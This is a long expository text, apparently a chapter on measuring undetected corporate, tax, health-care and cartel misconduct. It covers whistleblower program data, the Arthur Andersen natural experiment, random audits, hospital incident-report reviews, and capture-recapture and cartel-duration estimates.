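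Engstrom could study about 4,000 suits, but roughly 3,000 others were still sealed. Many of those were recent suits that the department was still investigating, and a few involved state secrets. Others had ended but stayed sealed because a judge or government lawyer had forgotten to have them unsealed, or because the whistleblower still worked for the company and had persuaded the judge to keep the case secret. The records of completed suits that Leder-Luis requested from the department in 2018 were less complete for suits filed after 2012, so an analyst who didn't know about the seals might have thought whistleblowing had become rarer.

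Private settlements hide other information. A whistleblower who was fired may sue the employer for retaliation as well as fraud. The whistleblower keeps all the money from the employment claim but only a share of the fraud recovery, so both sides can gain by attributing more of the settlement to the firing. Employment settlements are often confidential, and Engstrom's recovery figures leave out damages for retaliation. The public record can therefore understate both the fraud and the harm to the person who reported it.

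The SEC publishes an order when it makes an award, but Platt notes that the orders leave out the defendant, the type of misconduct, the percentage awarded and the whistleblower's relationship to the firm. By mid-2022, the agency had not named a company in a final order since 2017. So outsiders usually can't match an award to a fraud or find out how large the fraud was.

The SEC also published fewer statistics about its program in fiscal 2022. Platt found that its annual report dropped six kinds of information that earlier reports had included:

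- how many award winners were insiders and how many were outsiders
- how many of the insiders had first reported internally
- how many winners had prompted a new investigation, and how many had helped with an existing one
- where reports came from, by US state and foreign country
- how many lawyers worked in the whistleblower office
- how many investigations and inquiries involving whistleblowers' reports the office was tracking

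Some of these numbers are important for interpreting the awards. About 40% of the winners in fiscal 2021 were outsiders, such as defrauded investors or market experts, so the number of awards doesn't show how many employees spoke up. In 2022 the SEC gave $14 million to Carson Block, a short seller (an investor who bets that share prices will fall). The number of open matters, more than 1,300 in 2021, is useful because it includes reports that helped the agency but never led to an award, for instance because the sanctions were too small. Platt suggests that the SEC might have been short of staff, indifferent to public accountability, unsure of its own data or trying to hide something, but concedes that it is impossible to tell which.

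### The cases behind a Medicare study

Researchers rarely document how they got from all the known cases to the ones they analyzed. Leder-Luis does so for the study of Medicare fraud:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Completed health care qui tam suits, through 2012 | 3,269 |
| Suits that recovered money | 1,167 |
| Press releases about Medicare and whistleblowing, 1994–2014 | 325 |
| Press releases that might be matched to Medicare billing data | 170 |
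| Groups of cases with similar allegations | 54 |
| Groups analyzed | 4 |

The first two numbers come from Justice Department records, which do not describe what each defendant allegedly did. To find these descriptions, Leder-Luis searched the department's press releases separately. The 325 releases are therefore not a subset of the 1,167 successful suits, and dividing 325 by 1,167 would not give the share of successful suits that became public.

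The four groups were those with settlements of over $100 million that Leder-Luis could identify in the billing data. Others were left out mainly because the suits began before 1999, when the available data start. The four groups cover 29 press releases and $1.9 billion, or about 7% of the money from health care whistleblower settlements. The average is about $65 million per release, while the median successful health care suit brought in $1.5 million. Leder-Luis's estimate that the four groups saved Medicare nearly $19 billion is therefore evidence about very large cases, and a typical suit may save more or less for each dollar recovered.

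### Which way each filter misleads

Treating the public cases as typical leads to predictable mistakes. The table gives the likely direction of each, inferred mostly from incentives because researchers have measured only a few of these effects.

| Filter | Frauds look | Reports look | Retaliation looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees notice some frauds | Larger | No clear effect | No clear effect |
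| Employees decide whether to speak up | Larger | No clear effect | Rarer |
| Firms resolve some reports internally | No clear effect | No clear effect | More common |
| Lawyers choose their clients | Larger | Stronger | More common |
| Agencies choose their cases | Larger | Stronger | No clear effect |
| Some cases fail | No clear effect | Stronger | No clear effect |
| Courts keep some suits sealed | No clear effect | Stronger | More common |
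| Parties settle privately | Smaller | No clear effect | Rarer |
| Agencies publicize some successes | Larger | Stronger | No clear effect |

Several filters make the typical fraud look larger than it is. A big fraud tends to involve more employees who might notice it, and the award for reporting it is bigger. But large frauds don't always happen at large companies, and the department's reluctance to join suits against the biggest firms may make those firms appear to commit less fraud than they do.

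Public successes also make reports look stronger than they are on average. Someone who looks at all the suits can make the opposite mistake by assuming that every failed suit was baseless. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos note that only 30% of the suits in their sample ended in a settlement, which raises the concern that rewards attract many meritless claims, but some of the other 70% may have been sound.

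The share of public whistleblowers who suffered retaliation could be well above or below the share among everyone who reports, because the filters have opposing effects. People who expect their employer to punish them often keep quiet, so the most intimidating firms may produce no cases. But an employee who has already been fired has less to lose by suing and more reason to see a lawyer. Seals also raise the share of fired employees among the visible cases, because some whistleblowers who still have their jobs persuade judges to keep their suits secret. Engstrom writes that the unsealed suits contain more current employees, but that seems to be a slip, since the reason given for the seals implies the reverse.

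### What agencies could publish safely

Some of this secrecy is justified, because exposure can end a whistleblower's career and the fear of it may keep people silent. The law also forbids the SEC from disclosing information that "could reasonably be expected to reveal the identity of a whistleblower." Schweller and Schepis add that the agency was less secretive than its critics claimed, since it spent two years answering Platt's requests and withheld the names of law firms in only three cases.

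Platt argues that totals of the kind the SEC used to publish could not identify anyone, because the agency handles thousands of reports a year, often takes years to make an award, and uses broad categories such as "insider." This is convincing for national totals but less so for a table of reports by country, because a manager in a small country with only a few listed companies might guess who sent the country's only report. The SEC could solve this by grouping countries with few reports together.

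Platt also wants the SEC to compare successful and unsuccessful reports. The agency could publish how many in each group came from insiders, how many came through lawyers, what misconduct they alleged and what evidence they included. According to The Regulatory Review, Platt would have agencies record separately how much award money goes to whistleblowers and how much to their lawyers.

The most useful addition for measurement would be a table that follows each year's reports through the later stages. For reports that arrived in 2021, for example, it would give the number that led to an investigation, an enforcement action, a payment and a public announcement. The Justice Department could do the same for qui tam suits and add how many remain sealed and for how long, without naming any defendant. Such tables would reveal t, s and p, and would show whether public cases rose because more reports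 arrived or because an agency took up more of them. They could not reveal n or r, because agencies have no record of the frauds that employees missed or kept to themselves.

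## Estimating hidden misconduct by searching a sample independently

Researchers can estimate unreported misconduct by searching one group much more thoroughly than usual and comparing the rate of misconduct they find with the rate normally detected. Searching everywhere this thoroughly would cost too much.

Suppose routine inspections find serious hygiene violations in 2% of a city's restaurants each year. Inspectors then pick 100 restaurants at random, search every kitchen thoroughly and find violations in 10 of them. If the thorough search missed nothing, about 10% of all restaurants have violations and routine inspections catch one in five of those, so the detection likelihood, σ, is 0.2.

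This method works only if the chosen restaurants are as likely as the others to break the rules and the thorough search finds every violation. Even then, it measures only the misconduct committed, N(1 − ω) in the earlier equation, and not N and ω separately.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

The best-known estimate of this kind for corporate fraud relies on the unplanned scrutiny that followed the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. In 2001, Andersen audited about one in five large US public companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke that autumn and caused Andersen's collapse. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists, short sellers and the clients' own directors also had reason to look for similar fraud.

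In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this burst of scrutiny as their thorough search. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other US companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the extra scrutiny could expose this misconduct but could not have deterred anyone from starting it.

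Let F be the share of firms committing fraud, and assume that it is the same in both groups. Let c be the probability that the extra scrutiny catches a fraud at a former Andersen client. The share of ordinary firms that get caught is then F × σ, and the share of former Andersen clients that get caught is F × c. Dividing the first by the second gives:

rate at other firms ÷ rate at former Andersen clients = σ ÷ c

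F cancels out, so the researchers do not need to know how much fraud there is. If the extra scrutiny catches everything, c is 1 and the ratio equals σ.

The researchers used four measures of misconduct. The narrowest covers investor lawsuits over problems that an auditor exposed, for instance by resigning or by refusing to give the accounts a clean opinion. The others are enforcement releases in which the SEC alleges accounting misconduct, restatements (corrections to published accounts, leaving out clerical errors) and securities class actions of all kinds. The study gives the total number of cases and the ratio for each measure, which together imply these figures:

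| Measure | Former Andersen clients caught | Other firms caught | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over problems an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| All securities class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

Dyck and colleagues trust the first two measures most, because new auditors are well placed to find accounting problems. Combining them gives an estimated detection rate (σ) of 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so about two-thirds of the misconduct went undetected in normal times.

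"Misconduct" is a safer word than "fraud" here. Companies almost always settle these lawsuits before a verdict, so the alleged fraud is rarely proven, and a restatement doesn't require intent to deceive.

### Why the estimate is an upper bound

The new auditors probably did not find everything. About a quarter of former Andersen clients kept the same audit partner, who took the account to another firm and may have been reluctant to expose past mistakes. Some class actions also concern matters that no auditor would notice. For example, investors sued the auction house Sotheby's because it had not told them that its revenues depended on fixing prices with Christie's.

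If the extra scrutiny did not reveal every fraud, c is less than 1 and the true σ is lower than the ratio. Suppose the scrutiny revealed 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients. The true σ would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26, and total fraud would be almost four times the detected amount instead of three times. This is why Dyck and colleagues call their σ an upper bound and their estimate of total fraud a lower bound.

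The Enron scandal probably also made auditors and the SEC more alert to misconduct at companies that had never used Andersen. Those companies would then have been caught more often than in normal times, which would again push the ratio above the normal σ.

But the bound depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. Let k be the amount of fraud at Andersen's clients divided by the amount at the other firms. Then:

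σ = ratio × k × c

If Andersen's clients committed 50% more fraud and the scrutiny caught all of it, the true σ would be 0.5, well above the estimate. If k were 1.25 and c were 0.8, the two errors would cancel exactly.

### Whether Andersen's clients were more fraudulent

Dyck and colleagues used data from 1998 to 2000, before the Enron scandal, to test the assumption that Andersen's clients were as honest as other companies. Class actions affected 7.0% of Andersen's clients and 8.5% of other companies, and SEC accounting enforcement affected 3.5% and 4.6%, respectively. Restatements were more common among Andersen's clients, at 16.4% compared with 13.7%, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.13). Andersen's criminal conviction was for obstruction of justice, not bad auditing, and the courts later overturned it, so its association with Enron is not strong evidence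 against the assumption.

These comparisons count only the cases that somebody caught, so they are less reassuring than they seem. If Andersen was a lax auditor, its clients could have committed more fraud and got away with more of it, leaving the two groups with similar rates of detected fraud. Two further tests avoid this problem by using warning signs in the accounts themselves, such as suspiciously fast sales growth. On one test, 32% of Andersen's clients scored above the threshold for concern, compared with 41% of other companies. Once the researchers adjusted for industry, size, debt and profitability, neither test showed a significant difference between the groups.

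The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well but can't rule out a modest difference. If the gap in restatements were real, k would be about 1.2 and σ for restatements would rise from 0.34 to 0.40.

Extra scrutiny can also create cases. A new auditor who sees a debatable accounting choice has little to lose by insisting on a restatement, because the blame falls on a predecessor that no longer exists. Lawyers may likewise have found former Andersen clients easier to sue. Like a higher k, such cases would make σ look lower than it is.

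An earlier study of Andersen's clients shows how much the estimate depends on which companies are compared. Krishnan and colleagues looked at how often the four largest surviving audit firms warned that a company might not stay in business. Among large companies, the firms warned 5.6% of former Andersen clients and 2.3% of others, which would imply a σ of about 0.41. But among small companies, they warned only 6.2% of former Andersen clients and 14.5% of others, probably because they had accepted almost all of Andersen's large clients but only the safest small ones. When Dyck and colleagues included small companies that had gone to lesser-known auditors, former Andersen clients again had more detected misconduct. The estimates of σ were 0.29 for class actions, 0.42 for restatements and 0.64 for SEC enforcement, though the last was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

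### How much rests on a few cases

The auditor-exposed estimate of 0.29 is based on seven former Andersen clients, and it would have been 0.51 if three of those cases had stayed hidden. The restatement estimates stay between 0.30 and 0.40 when any one industry or region is left out, but leaving out communications and transport companies raises the auditor-exposed estimate to 0.59. The published ratios imply that four of the seven cases came from that sector, where Andersen had an unusually large share of the clients. Dyck and colleagues report that their results hold up when they leave out one industry or region at a time, which is true for restatements but not for the auditor-exposed estimate. The restatement figures are therefore the stronger evidence, and restatements also account for 168 of the 189 cases behind the preferred estimate.

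The researchers repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded. If former Andersen clients tended to get caught more often for reasons other than the extra scrutiny, the ratio should have stayed well below 1. Instead it was 0.98 for SEC enforcement and 1.12 for restatements. For class actions it was 0.63. This was not significantly different from 1, but with only 53 cases, it was not clearly different from the earlier 0.47 either.

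The placebo period also helps test whether the new auditors only found frauds that would have surfaced a year or two later anyway. If so, the other companies should have caught up after 2003, with more cases than former Andersen clients and a ratio above 1. The restatement ratio of 1.12 is consistent with a little catching up, but not with enough to explain a threefold difference.

### From a third detected to a tenth of firms

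In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later led to a class action. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 gives about 10%, the study's main estimate of the share of large public companies committing fraud in a given year. The 95% confidence interval is 7% to 14%.

That interval covers only chance variation in σ. The calculation also applies a σ estimated mostly from restatements to class actions, which have their own estimate of 0.47. Using 0.47 would give an estimate of 7.2% of companies committing fraud each year. Dyck and colleagues have a reasonable argument for the lower σ, since new auditors could not have found every kind of fraud that leads to a class action. But people work harder to hide frauds than accounting errors, so the share that normally gets caught may differ between the two. The 7.2% estimate follows more directly from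 the data than the 10% estimate, which requires an extra judgment.

By the same method, an estimated 41% of companies have accounts that would need more than a clerical correction. The researchers warn that this does not mean 41% of companies committed serious misreporting, because many of the errors may have been inconsequential.

They then estimate what fraud costs shareholders. Earlier research suggests a company loses about 25% of its market value when a fraud is exposed and about 11% when it stays hidden. With a third of frauds detected and a tenth of companies committing fraud, the average annual loss is 1.6% of total equity value, or $830 billion in 2021. This figure may be too high, because the detected frauds lasted almost two years on average and the calculation appears to count the one-time fall in share price again in each year of a fraud. But it leaves out losses to lenders,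 employees and suppliers.

An estimate like this can still help judge a law, because it shows how much fraud the law would have to prevent to pay for itself. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts after Enron, cost companies about $19.9 billion a year. By the study's figures, each one-point drop in the percentage of companies committing fraud would have saved shareholders about $25 billion a year. So the Act would have been worth its costs if it cut that percentage from 10% to just over 9%. A government could set a similar target for a whistleblower program, though it would still have to find out whether the program met it.

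The study can't supply that missing information for current programs. Its estimate of σ uses only misconduct that began before December 2001, and the SEC's award program started a decade later. If σ has risen since then, whistleblowers may be part of the reason, but finding out would require another search as thorough as the one Andersen's collapse prompted.

### Random tax audits

A tax authority can draw its own sample without waiting for a scandal. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects US federal taxes, audits a random sample of individual tax returns in its National Research Program. Random selection satisfies the first assumption, because the audited taxpayers should differ from other taxpayers only by chance. The second assumption is still a problem, because an examiner can overlook misreporting in a randomly chosen return as easily as in any other.

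GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) examines how the IRS uses these audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people and businesses owe and the tax they pay on time. For 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated the gap at $496 billion a year, or about 15% of the tax owed. For the largest part of the gap, income that individuals fail to report, examiners found errors worth $145 billion a year, but the IRS published an estimate of $278 billion.

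The extra $133 billion comes from a correction called detection controlled estimation. If some examiners keep finding more unpaid tax than others on similar returns, the others are probably missing something. Suppose the best examiners find an average of $1,000 per return and the rest find $500. A statistician can then estimate that the rest miss about half of the unpaid tax and scale up their results. The actual method is more complicated, but it also uses differences between examiners to estimate what they missed.

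The correction implies that the audits caught only about 52% of the tax that individuals underreported. The GAO criticized the IRS for not studying what makes up the rest, even though the correction nearly doubles the estimate. The IRS also publishes no margin of error for the tax gap.

Most enforcement searches are no more thorough than an audit, so this result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that c is 1 elsewhere. If the new auditors of Andersen's clients had also caught only 52% of the fraud, σ would be 0.17, and about a fifth of large companies would have been committing fraud each year. Company auditors and tax examiners do different jobs, so the 52% may not carry over, but the calculation gives an idea of how much the assumption matters.

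Comparing examiners can't reveal what all of them miss. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, using enforcement campaigns that exposed evasion by other means. They found that random audits missed sophisticated evasion through offshore accounts and pass-through businesses, whose profits are taxed on the owners' returns. Estimates that rely only on random audits therefore understate evasion by the people with the highest incomes. An earlier version of the paper limited this finding to the audit methods of 2006 to 2013, so newer methods may do better. But the IRS has reported that even its top examiners might not consistently detect everything in such complex returns.

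A random audit could miss the evasion that whistleblowers are best at exposing, because insiders are most useful where records are misleading. A banker who set up a secret account knows about it even if nothing in the client's tax return looks odd. If audits missed such accounts, an evaluator who relied on audits would underestimate both the amount of evasion and the program's effectiveness.

Auditors also struggle to tell dishonesty from confusion. The tax gap includes unpaid tax from people who misunderstood a complicated rule, and the IRS does not have the data to separate them from people who cheated. So a clearer tax form could shrink the gap without making anyone more honest.

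The estimates also arrive late. The IRS published its figures for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, because examiners had to finish the audits first. For more recent years it projects the tax gap, which it put at $696 billion for 2022. But the GAO notes that the projections for 2020 and 2021 generally assume that people complied at the same rates as in 2014 to 2016. An evaluator could not use such projections to test whether a whistleblower program had improved compliance, because they assume that compliance rates stayed the same.

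### Improper payments in Medicare

Medicare also uses random samples. Each year reviewers request the medical records for a sample of paid claims from doctors and hospitals and check whether each payment followed the rules. If 7% of the money in the sample should not have been paid, they estimate that about 7% of all such payments were improper. Leder-Luis and Malani report that improper payments across federal health insurance exceeded $100 billion in 2023, while the government recovers about $5 billion a year through antifraud enforcement.

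An improper payment is not necessarily fraudulent, so we can't conclude that the government misses 95% of the fraud. A payment can count as improper because a doctor forgot to sign the notes, a clerk entered the wrong billing code by mistake, or a hospital failed to send a record in time. Nobody lied in these cases, and the patient may have received the right care.

Reviewing a sample also misses some fraud, because reviewers mostly see what the provider chooses to write down. How much they catch depends on the scheme. In upcoding, a provider delivers a cheap service and bills for an expensive one. A reviewer can catch this if the medical record is accurate, but not if the provider has also exaggerated the illness in the record. In medical necessity fraud, the provider delivers and bills for care that the patient doesn't need, so the reviewer has to judge the patient's condition from notes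 by someone who profits from making it sound serious. Kickbacks may leave no trace in the medical record. If a laboratory pays a doctor to order its tests, every test may be properly documented, and only someone who knows about the payment can report it.

The $100 billion is therefore neither an estimate of fraud nor a limit on it. Leder-Luis and Malani suggest that US health care fraud, public and private, costs between $10 billion and $200 billion a year. They roughly double the $5 billion and $100 billion figures because private insurers spend nearly as much as the government. The range gives a sense of scale, but fraud with convincing paperwork could push the true figure above $200 billion.

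The improper payment rate is also a poor measure of a whistleblower program. It could fall by half if Medicare taught doctors to fill in forms properly, even if every fraud continued. It might hardly change if a whistleblower program persuaded laboratories to stop paying kickbacks.

### The GAO's simulation of federal fraud

In 2024 the GAO estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, based on data from fiscal 2018 to 2022. The estimate covers federal spending and leaves out tax fraud. The tax audits and the Medicare reviews searched a sample, but the GAO instead collected data on known cases from agencies and their inspectors general. It divided fraud into fraud that courts had confirmed, fraud that officials had detected but not proved, and undetected fraud.

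It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is, given those ranges.

The hard part is choosing the range for undetected fraud. As a made-up example, suppose agencies detect $20 billion of fraud a year and σ, the share of fraud detected, is between 5% and 10%. Total fraud is then between $200 billion and $400 billion, and all of the uncertainty comes from σ. A good random sample might narrow that range, but running the simulation more times would not.

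The GAO's estimate shows that federal fraud probably costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, not tens of billions, but its range is much too wide to show whether a program works. Preventing $50 billion of fraud a year would be an extraordinary success, yet the total could fall by that much and still be within the GAO's range.

### Checking hospital incident reports against patients' records

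Hospitals offer a more direct test of a reporting system. Nearly all of them ask staff to file an incident report when medical care harms a patient, and outsiders can find the harm independently in the patient's medical record. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has used these records to estimate how much harm the reporting systems miss.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm. Doctors then examined 420 cases in detail and identified 302 harmful events, from infections that needed extra treatment to fatal bleeding. Inspectors then described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether anyone had reported it.

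Hospitals responded about 293 of the events, and their staff had reported 40 of these (14%). Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The inspectors asked for the reports about two years later, so hospitals may not have found some of them, or may not have wanted to share them. But the true share would reach half only if hospitals had missed or withheld more than a hundred reports.

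Hospital managers mostly gave reasons other than fear of punishment for the missing reports, though fear may have kept some staff quiet. For 62% of all the events, they thought staff had not realized they should report the event, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, the tubes that drain a patient's bladder or deliver drugs. Hospitals had trained staff to report falls, while infections from catheters were so common that people may have stopped thinking of them as incidents.

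A manager who had only the incident reports would have concluded that falls were a much bigger problem than catheters. Some managers told the inspectors that a rise in reports could mean more harm or better reporting. A record review can distinguish the two. Suppose a hospital's reports rise from 140 to 280 a year. If reviews show that staff reported 14% of harmful events in the first year and 28% in the second, there were about 1,000 events in each year, and the rise came from better reporting.

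The inspectors repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left the hospital in October 2018. This time the doctors found 299 harmful events, and hospitals responded about 266 of them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reports that hospitals had failed to record about half (49%). The companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), compares this with the earlier 86% and suggests that hospitals had improved.

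Hospitals had definitely recorded 94 of the 266 patient harm events, or 35%. For another 16%, inspectors could not tell whether the hospitals had recorded them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The true share was therefore between 35% and 51%, and counting every event not classed as missed as recorded could overstate it.

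The two reviews also measured different things. The first covered incident reports, while the second also counted other ways of spotting harm. Of the 94 recorded events, hospitals had found 54% through their own reviews of medical records and 40% through systems that monitor patients in real time. Hospitals may have become much better at detecting harm without their staff becoming any more willing to report it. We can't tell from the newer figures whether staff became more willing, which is the more important question for research on whistleblowing.

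Severe events were no more likely to be recorded than minor ones in either review, so a reporting system may miss even the worst cases. Even when hospitals recorded an event, they often did not report it to outside authorities. Medicare or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94, and they reported 5. The ten unreported events included two deaths, one of them a patient who had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue.

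HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists reviews that found similar gaps elsewhere. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and hospitalization, and home health agencies failed to report more than half of such falls.

The 14% reporting rate for patient harm shouldn't be applied to fraud, because harm to patients is not the same as misconduct. Doctors judged that better care could have prevented only 43% of the harm in the 2018 sample, and a nurse who reports an infection usually isn't accusing anyone of a crime. Employees might report fraud less often because they fear retaliation, or more often because fraud is plainly wrong. The method could still be used wherever misconduct leaves records that someone else can check. Reviewers could draw a random sample of a company's expense claims or safety tests, look for violations, and count how many had been reported to the company's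 hotline.

Medical records are also incomplete, so the 14% reporting rate covers only the harm that reviewers could find. The inspectors checked whether staff had reported the events in the records, but not how many staff reports described harm that the reviewers had missed. With both numbers, they could have started to estimate how much harm neither the staff nor the reviewers had found.

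## Estimating hidden misconduct from detected cases alone

Thorough searches of a random sample are rare, so researchers often have only a list of the cases that enforcers caught. Some have tried to estimate the number of hidden cases from patterns in that list, such as how often the same offender appears twice or how long each offense lasted. These methods are cheap, but each needs an assumption about the missing cases that researchers can't verify from the list.

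### Capture-recapture

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate animal populations. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, put them back and later catch another batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish.

Let n₁ be the number caught in the first search, n₂ the number caught in the second, and m the number caught in both. If the second search is equally likely to catch every member of the population N, the marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the population:

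m ÷ n₂ = n₁ ÷ N, so N = n₁n₂ ÷ m

The hospital review of 2008 patients provided almost all of these numbers. Doctors found about 300 harmful events in the medical records, and staff had reported 40 of them. Suppose staff had reported 60 harmful events among the same patients, including 20 that the doctors missed. The estimated total, N, would then be 300 × 60 ÷ 40, or 450. Doctors and staff together would have identified 320 different events, so both would have missed about 130.

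The formula fails if getting caught in one search changes the chance of getting caught in the other, or if some offenders are easier for everyone to catch. In this made-up example, two agencies look for the same kind of fraud and each catches 200 cases:

| What happens | True number of frauds | Caught by both | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agencies search independently | 1,000 | 40 | 1,000 |
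| Both catch 30% of the careless half and 10% of the careful half | 1,000 | 50 | 800 |
| The agencies share leads | 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| The agencies avoid each other's cases | 1,000 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Neither agency can catch a further 1,000 frauds | 2,000 | 40 | 1,000 |

In whistleblower programs, a report from an insider often prompts an audit, so reports and audits identify many of the same cases. An analyst who treated them as independent searches would mistake this large overlap for evidence that little fraud was hidden.

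An agency could avoid this by auditing a random sample of firms without telling the auditors which ones whistleblowers had named. The audit wouldn't have to catch every fraud, as long as it had the same chance of catching each one. Only one of the two searches has to meet this condition, so it wouldn't matter that whistleblowers notice some frauds more than others. But no design helps with frauds that neither search can catch, since they don't change n₁, n₂ or m.

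### Cartels that the European Commission caught twice

Because competition authorities don't usually run two separate searches for cartels, Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg*, treated each year of European Commission enforcement as a new search and firms caught more than once as recaptured animals. According to the UK Data Service, the data cover 588 firms in EU-wide cartels that the Commission discovered between 1985 and 2009. Ormosi concluded that the Commission discovers fewer than a fifth of colluding firms.

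Each firm has a capture history, with a 1 for every year the Commission caught it and a 0 for every other year. In an earlier version of the study, Ormosi's *A tip of the iceberg* (2011), the chemical company Akzo has a 1 for 1997, 1998, 1999, 2000 and 2002. Most firms have only a single 1.

The model has two unknowns. One is p, the probability that the Commission catches a firm in a given year if the firm is still catchable. The other is φ (phi), the probability that a catchable firm stays catchable until the next year. Suppose both are constant and a firm's history over four years is 1, 0, 1, 0. After its first capture, it must have stayed catchable and escaped, then stayed catchable and been caught, and then either dropped out or escaped again. The probability of all this is:

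φ(1 − p) × φp × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − p)]

If φ is 0.9 and p is 0.15, the answer is about 9%. A computer repeats this calculation for every firm and looks for the values of φ and p that make the full set of histories most likely. It can also let p vary from year to year.

The yearly estimates are very rough because repeat offenders are scarce. In the 2011 version, only 94 of the 492 firms were repeat offenders, and the estimate of p was 43% for 1992 but zero for seven of the 21 years. A zero means only that none of the firms caught that year had been caught before. The average over many years is more reliable. *Known unknowns* (Ashton, Burnett and colleagues, 2021) reports an average of about 13–17% a year for the published version.

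Ormosi describes the estimate as an upper bound on the detection rate. It uses data only from firms the Commission has caught at least once, and firms it never catches are presumably harder to catch. Large firms also have many divisions that might collude, so the chance of catching the firm is higher than the chance of catching any one division.

But other errors could make the estimate too low. Suppose the Commission caught a firm in 1990, the firm then behaved honestly for nine years, and in 2000 it joined a new cartel and was caught at once. The model would count this firm as having evaded the Commission for nine years. Firms may also hide their collusion better after a first conviction, which would make repeat offenders harder to catch than first-time offenders. Ormosi outlines a model that would address the first problem by treating colluding and competing as separate states, but it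 needs far more data.

Ormosi's estimates of φ imply that only 29% of firms remained catchable in the year after a capture, compared with 88% in other years. Some of the firms that dropped out may have closed or stopped colluding, but others may have learned to avoid the Commission for good. Ormosi acknowledges that the model can't distinguish a firm that has stopped colluding from one that "colludes too well."

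Readers can also easily mistake a yearly detection rate for the share of cartels that are ever caught. If a cartel has a 15% chance of discovery each year and lasts six years, its chance of ever being discovered is 1 − 0.85⁶, or about 62%, so the detection likelihood, σ, is 0.62, not 0.15.

Ashton and colleagues applied the same approach to UK financial firms from 2004 to 2016 and estimated that regulators detected fewer than one in four offenses. They also call this figure an upper bound, which depends on the same assumption that firms caught before are at least as easy to catch as others.

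### Estimating detection from how long cartels last

Another method uses how long the detected cartels lasted. If an authority caught half of all cartels every year, few would survive for ten years, so many old cartels among those detected would suggest that detection is slow.

Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*, turned this idea into a number. They used 184 price-fixing cases that the US Justice Department brought between 1961 and 1988, and assumed that a cartel has the same chance of ending in every year of its life. If the average lifetime is L years, the chance of ending within any one year is:

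1 − e^(−1/L)

Most studies find average lifetimes of five to seven years, which give yearly probabilities of 18% and 13%. Bryant and Eckard estimated that the chance of indictment was at most 13–17% a year.

The start dates help researchers estimate how many cartels are active at once. If six cartels form each year and last six years on average, about 36 are active at any time. But this number, like the lifetimes, covers only cartels that are eventually caught.

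Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, used the same method for the European Union and estimated a yearly detection probability of about 13%. They describe this probability as "conditional on being detected," meaning that it applies only to cartels that were eventually caught. Suppose 200 cartels are caught after an average of six years and another 1,000 are never caught. The method uses only the 200, so it gives 15% a year whether or not the other 1,000 exist.

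The recorded lifetimes are probably also too short. A cartel's official start is usually the earliest date with evidence, or a date that the authority and the defendants negotiated. If the average cartel really lasted eight years instead of six, the yearly probability of detection would be 12% instead of 15%.

### Why the lifetimes can't show how many cartels escape

Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us...*, identified a more basic problem with data on discovered cartels. Some of these cartels ended because an authority discovered them, but others may have already collapsed because one member undercut the rest.

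Let d be the yearly probability of discovery and b the yearly probability that the cartel breaks up by itself. The probability that it ends in a given year is:

1 − (1 − b)(1 − d)

Lifetimes reveal this total but not b or d separately. In all three rows of the following table, a cartel has a 17% chance of ending each year. The table follows a simple version of Harrington and Wei's model in assuming that a cartel that has just collapsed is as likely to be discovered as an active one.

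| Yearly chance of discovery (d) | Yearly chance of collapse (b) | Cartels ever discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0% | 100% |
| 8.5% | 9.3% | 50% |
| 1.7% | 15.6% | 10% |

Discovered cartels would have the same average lifetime in every row, about six years, so the share of cartels that escape discovery could be anything from almost none to almost all. Bryant and Eckard's estimate of 13–17% is an upper bound on the yearly chance of discovery. The actual chance equals that estimate only if cartels never collapse by themselves.

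Many people have mistaken Bryant and Eckard's figure for the chance of getting caught. Harrington and Wei cite a study that used 15% to calculate the best level for European fines, and a US appeals court brief that cited Bryant and Eckard for the claim that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington and Wei acknowledge that one of them had made the same mistake.

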